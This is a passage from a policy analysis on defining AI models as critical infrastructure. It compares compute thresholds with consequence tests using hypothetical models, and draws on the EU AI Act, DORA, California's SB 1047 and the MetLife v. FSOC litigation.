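| E | 2 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | Several payment systems, which have approved no other model |

The consequence test in this comparison covers a model if its loss or corruption would seriously disrupt essential services before operators could replace it.

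| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Covered | – | – | – | Covered |
| More than 10^25 operations | Covered | – | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| More than 100 billion parameters | Covered | – | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Consequence test | – | Covered | – | – | Covered |

For infrastructure law, the 10^26 threshold wrongly covers A, whose loss would not affect any hospital or utility, and wrongly leaves out B.

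Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds C and D, which the law doesn't need to cover, and still misses B. The size threshold makes the same four errors. No other compute or size threshold would do better, because B has the least training compute and the fewest parameters of the five, so any threshold low enough to cover B also covers the other four.

D is the hardest of the five to classify. No company can switch it off, but a flaw in the published file would reach every copy. The table is based on operators using D for work they could do another way for a few days. If fifty dispatch centres relied on it with no fallback, the consequence test would cover D as well.

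### If C's rivals have no room

The consequence test doesn't cover C only because its rivals can take on its users. If C handled 40% of all use and its rivals had the 15% headroom assumed earlier, they could absorb less than a quarter of its work. Hospitals would then compete for that capacity with hundreds of millions of other users, and the test would probably cover C.

C could become critical without its provider doing anything. This would happen if a rival closed a data centre or won enough new customers to use up its spare capacity. C's provider couldn't predict this, because companies don't publish their spare capacity.

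A regulator could also miss the change by asking each customer separately whether it could switch providers. Under the European Commission's rules for applying DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, the European Supervisory Authorities count the firms for which no alternative provider has "the required capacity". If an authority asked a thousand hospitals whether another provider had room for them, each could truthfully answer yes, because any large rival has room for one more hospital, though it may not have room for all thousand at once. The authority would have to ask the rivals how much work they could take in total.

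A law that made C's rivals serve essential operators first might keep C off the list, since essential work is probably a small share of the total. Such a law would be cheaper than supervising C and would also help if another provider failed.

### Requiring both tests, or either

A legislature might require both more than 10^25 operations and serious consequences, hoping to combine the clarity of a compute threshold with the accuracy of a consequence test. This rule would drop A, C and D and keep E. It would still miss B, because a second condition can only remove models that the compute threshold covers, not add others.

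E might not stay on the list for long either. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, then two years from now a developer could train an equally able successor to E with:

(2 × 10^26) ÷ 36 ≈ 5.6 × 10^24 operations

The payment systems could switch to the successor and depend on it just as heavily, but the law would no longer cover it.

A rule covering any model that passes either test would instead include all five. That is too many to inspect, though it may be acceptable for a duty as light as filling in a form.

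California's legislature tried both ways of combining criteria in one bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to be expected to perform similarly to a 2024 model trained with that many. The final version covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an Institute for Law & AI paper that compares the drafts, explains that the May draft guarded against missing efficient models, while the final version guarded against covering models that had become cheap to train.

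Neither version included information about who used the model. The paper treats the setting in which people use a model as useful supporting information that is usually not enough to define a frontier model on its own. That setting is the most important information for deciding whether a model is infrastructure.

### How the AI Act combines its tests

Compute plays a smaller role in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

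The European Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text from July 2026, sets out the procedure. The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training ends, because developers reserve their computing in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out.

Along with the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception because of its "specific characteristics", but it has to prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

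Below the threshold, the burden shifts to the Commission. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Springflod's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the seven criteria it must consider:

1. The number of parameters.
2. The quality or size of the training data.
3. The training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy.
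4. The kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences.
5. Its results on tests of ability, including its autonomy and the tools it can use.
6. Whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market.
7. The number of registered end-users.

The Act presumes a high market impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption covers only the sixth of seven criteria. The Commission must still consider the other six, and the Act doesn't specify how to weigh them.

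Five of the seven criteria concern how the developer built the model or what it can do. The other two count users, whatever their type. If B's business users were 150 hospitals and 50 insurers, it would fall far short of the 10,000 that trigger the presumption, while a tool that wrote advertisements for 12,000 shops would exceed that number. Open-weight models like D may have many users but hardly any registered ones.

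The European Commission could still try to designate B, because its explanation of systemic risk includes harm from models that are not the most advanced but "have an equivalent impact". B's provider would reply that the model is small, old and unremarkable on tests, and most of the criteria would support that argument. Even if the Commission won, the resulting duties would mainly concern dangerous capabilities and do little to keep B running.

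A might fall outside the Act, because Springflod's text excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. C, D and E would all fall under the presumption. C's provider couldn't rebut it by showing that customers could switch within hours, because the exception depends on the model's own characteristics rather than on the market.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

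### What an infrastructure version would look like

A legislature could borrow the Act's structure and replace the compute threshold with a measure of dependence. For example, the law could presume that a model is critical if at least 50 essential operators, or operators serving at least 500,000 people, report that they could not do without it for a day. That would probably cover B and E. A provider could check whether its model met the threshold by looking at a number the authority published.

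The grounds for rebuttal would have to change too. A provider could rebut the presumption by showing that operators had switched to another model in a drill and kept working. Since operators hold most of this evidence, the provider would need access to the reports used to list it. The authority could still designate a service below the threshold, but it would bear the burden of proof.

The AI Act requires the provider to rebut the presumption, which would be harder to do here. If operators exaggerate their dependence, perhaps to get help or priority, the provider would have to disprove their claims without being able to inspect them. The authority could check a sample of the operators' reports before applying the presumption.

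### Reports first, heavier duties later

Every design so far works only if someone already knows which operators use which model. A law could start with a reporting duty to gather that information, then apply the expensive duties only to models that the reports show to be important.

A very broad trigger makes sense at the reporting stage, where unnecessary coverage costs less. If a report costs a provider €20,000 and full supervision costs €5 million, covering A, C and D unnecessarily wastes €60,000 on reports, compared with €15 million on supervision. A's provider could complete its report with one line stating that nobody outside the company uses the model.

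Training compute and user numbers alone would miss B, which was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and has only 200 business customers. Providers would therefore also have to report any sale they know supports an essential function. Operators would have to report the models they use, which would cover those sold through an intermediary.

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, recommended tiers of this kind to California, with separate definitions for separate duties. They regard compute as an excellent first filter for frontier models and suggest adding capability tests. For infrastructure, the second filter has to be evidence of use, because a capability test would probably put A at the top of the list.

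A tiered law might look like this:

| Tier | What triggers it | What the provider must do | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10^25 operations, 10 million users, or any known sale for an essential function | Register the model and name the essential operators it knows of | A, B, C, D, E |
| Warn | At least three essential operators use the model for work they must keep running | Report incidents, and give notice before changing or retiring the model | B, C, D, E |
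| Keep running | The consequence test | Accept inspection, reserve capacity for essential operators, and plan for its own failure | B, E |

Placing C in the second tier assumes that a few hospitals use it. D's developer would have lighter versions of the first two duties, because it can't see who runs the model or update their copies.

Tiers make narrowly missing a threshold matter less. If C's rivals ran short of capacity, C's provider would already be reporting incidents and the authority would already know its customers, so moving it up a tier would take less time than starting from scratch. However, tiers also add two boundaries for companies to dispute.

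### When precision is worth paying for

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives an economic account of when a legislature should settle the content of a law in advance. Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because someone has to work out the answer before any case arises, but less work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

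The better choice therefore depends partly on how many times someone has to apply the test. Say that a rule costs €4 million to write and €10,000 to apply to each provider, while a standard costs €1 million to write and €200,000 to apply:

| Providers to assess | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €4.05 million | €2 million |
| 300 | €7 million | €61 million |

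With these figures, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard at about 16 providers. Hundreds of companies must check whether a reporting duty applies to them, so that duty should be set by a rule, even a crude one. Regulators can use a standard to decide whether E deserves continuous supervision, because few cases reach that stage. DORA already works roughly this way, applying percentage thresholds before regulators use their judgement.

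The calculation leaves out the cost of errors and assumes that the rule lasts. If the authority had to rewrite a compute threshold every year at €4 million a time, it would spend €20 million in five years, not counting the cost of assessments.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. DORA's numerical step is a complex rule because it has many parts, all of which officials fixed in advance. The American phrase "catastrophic regional or national effects" is a simple standard. A consequence test can therefore be a rule if the legislature defines the consequences beforehand.

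Advance notice also encourages useful preparation. If the operators of the payment systems that use E knew that approving a second model would spare E's provider from supervision, they would have a reason to approve one, and the provider might help pay for it. Under a vague standard, neither the operators nor the provider could tell how much preparation was enough.

### How MetLife overturned its designation

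A consequence-based designation can also fail in court. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of American financial regulators, in 2010. FSOC can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States".

In July 2013 the council told MetLife, a large insurer, that the company was in the last stage of review. Council staff met with MetLife 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. In December 2014, 17 months after that notice, the council voted nine to one to designate the company. MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

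The court agreed that the law allowed the council to consider MetLife, and its standard of review was highly deferential. The council lost because of how it had reasoned:

- **It dropped its own test.** Its published guidance committed it to assessing how vulnerable a company was to distress. It skipped that step for MetLife and denied having changed anything.
- **It added up exposures without estimating losses.** It noted, for instance, that holders of $30.6 billion of MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses". It did not project how much they would lose or how that would damage the economy, and it refused to subtract the collateral that protected some of MetLife's creditors.
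- **It ignored the cost to MetLife.** The company had argued that billions of dollars in regulatory costs could make it weaker.

Collyer's opinion put the second failure bluntly: "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake with E. If the payment systems that use E handle €40 billion a day, a two-day outage would affect €80 billion, and an official might be tempted to put that figure in the designation. But if operators could process 70% of payments with older checks, the amount delayed would be:

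30% × €40 billion × 2 days = €24 billion

Even that is money arriving late, and most of it would not be lost. The authority would also have to estimate how many firms would miss payroll, or how many shops would run out of stock, before it could claim that the harm was national.

The wording of the statute also mattered. The council could have relied on a second ground in the same law, which covered threats that a company's size, interconnectedness or mix of activities could pose. Collyer wrote that the council's reasoning fit that ground, but the council had not invoked it. A legislature that wants to designate AI services because many operators share them should make shared dependence a ground in itself, and should specify whether the authority must estimate how likely a failure is. Such an estimate would be close to guesswork for an event like the government order that took Fable 5 offline.

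The government appealed the trial court's ruling but settled in January 2018, according to the encyclopedia entry *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right about the designation. The case also doesn't show that courts will reject consequence tests in general, because an authority that followed its own guidance, estimated the losses and considered the costs would have been in a much stronger position.

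### What happened to FSOC's power afterwards

The council has rewritten its guidance repeatedly since 2012. It added a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of the likelihood of distress in 2019, removed the likelihood assessment in 2023, and proposed in March 2026 to require both again. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposed cost-benefit step is consistent with the MetLife opinion.

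FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) would also require a threat of greater harm. The council would have to find a threat of "severe damage" to the broader economy, whereas the 2023 text referred to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The council would first try to address a risky activity across the whole market and name a single company only if that failed.

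One of the proposed steps would suit AI well. Before designating a company, the council would identify what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat. An AI authority could tell the payment systems that use E to approve and test a second model within a year, and designate E's provider only if they failed to do so.

The council had not used the power to designate a company of this kind for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. In July 2026 FDIC OIG (2026), the inspector general of the agency that insures American bank deposits, reported that the committee responsible for these designations had not met during the five years audited, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The lawsuit may be one reason, but administrations have also disagreed about whether to use the power at all. Still, an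 AI law that relied entirely on discretionary designation could end up with no models on its list. A presumption based on operator numbers would reduce that risk, because a model would enter the list unless somebody acted to remove it.

### Gaming the thresholds

Companies may change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. How much this matters depends on what they have to change.

A developer that wanted to avoid a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^24, or distil a larger model into one below the line. Hospitals would depend on the resulting model just as much. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It warns that definitions with several such layers easily drift away from their purpose, and connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds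 that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. Using compute to identify critical infrastructure adds another layer, because even a capable or risky model is critical only if essential operators come to rely on it.

Some responses to a consequence test would be welcome. If a provider helped its customers build a fallback or qualify a competitor, it would reduce the dependence that the law is meant to address.

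Other responses would only hide the dependence. A provider could divide its customers among subsidiaries so that no one company served 50 operators. It could write "not for critical use" into its contracts while knowing that ambulance dispatchers used the service. Operators could rate a model as easy to replace to avoid paperwork. To prevent this, the law could count affiliated companies together, go by actual use rather than contract terms, and require operators to test their fallbacks.

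Some companies might also game the test to be designated. If designation brought subsidies, faster permits or official recognition of importance, a provider could encourage its customers to describe it as irreplaceable. An authority should check high ratings as carefully as low ones and keep the benefits closely tied to the duties.

### Who changes the numbers, and how fast

The Commission can revise both the AI Act's compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria, but it has been slow to update the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months, but that the Commission had not committed to a change.

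LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. In September the public text in *AI Act Documents* still gave the threshold as 10^25. An infrastructure regulator would have reason to reverse those priorities, because raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude C and D and still leave B uncovered, whereas new criteria could at least take hospitals into account.

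American agencies face more procedural delay. The Institute for Law & AI's paper estimates that publishing a proposed rule, collecting comments and issuing the final version takes from several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted chip sales to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the process.

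The paper's example is the American export control on supercomputers in the 1990s, which used a threshold for theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed it, so the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. The agency needed the power to change the measure as well as the number.

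That wider power needs clear words in the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The paper illustrates the change with a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A court deferred to the department in 2011, but a court today would decide for itself which reading was better.

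An AI statute that covered services on which "many" essential operators depend would invite the same dispute. If the agency set the threshold at 50 operators, a provider with 60 could argue that "many" meant hundreds. Congress could largely avoid the problem by authorising the agency to set the number and to choose other measures of dependence. A very broad authorisation would also be legally risky, because the Court has become more sceptical of agencies that claim power over major economic questions without clear direction from Congress.

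Weil and colleagues suggest three ways to control such a power to update the law. A clause stating the law's purpose would limit how far an update could extend it, and reviews at fixed intervals would make changes predictable. The law would also name an updater with enough expertise and data. For critical infrastructure, the law could direct the agency to cover services whose failure operators could not withstand, and to remove any that they could replace in time.

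The criteria for removing a model from a category matter as much as those for adding one. The paper on frontier models discusses a definition under which a model leaves the category once regulators understand it well. Infrastructure law would often do the opposite, since a model like B becomes critical as it grows old and familiar. But E could stop being critical within hours if the payment systems approved a second model. Under the AI Act, a designated provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, which is longer than some models stay on sale. An infrastructure authority could review a case whenever operators' reports showed a large change.

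### What smaller firms would need to know

Small firms can be more certain that they are exempt under a compute threshold than under a consequence test. A company that adapts an existing model for a few customers uses a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations and can be almost certain that the law does not cover it. Under a consequence test, a firm with 30 staff could find itself covered because its scheduling tool had become indispensable to a region's hospitals.

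Weil and colleagues list exempting small businesses outright as one option. This would restore certainty but could exclude the supplier that matters. If a small company had taken over B from its original developer, an exemption would leave the hospitals no better off than before.

A better solution would be to impose heavy duties only after the authority notifies the firm in writing. The firm would then not have to guess whether it was critical, and could have a year to prepare. The law could also state that a provider serving fewer than, say, ten essential operators only has to file a short report unless it receives such a notice. This would protect nearly every start-up while still letting the authority impose heavy duties on a supplier whose only customer is a very large ambulance service.

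Cost would still be a problem. E's provider might be able to afford round-the-clock engineers and reserved computers, but the expense could ruin a small provider. If a firm stopped selling to hospitals to escape its duties, it would cause the disruption the law was meant to prevent. The authority could let a small firm meet its obligations through a larger host, or have the hospitals that benefit share the cost.
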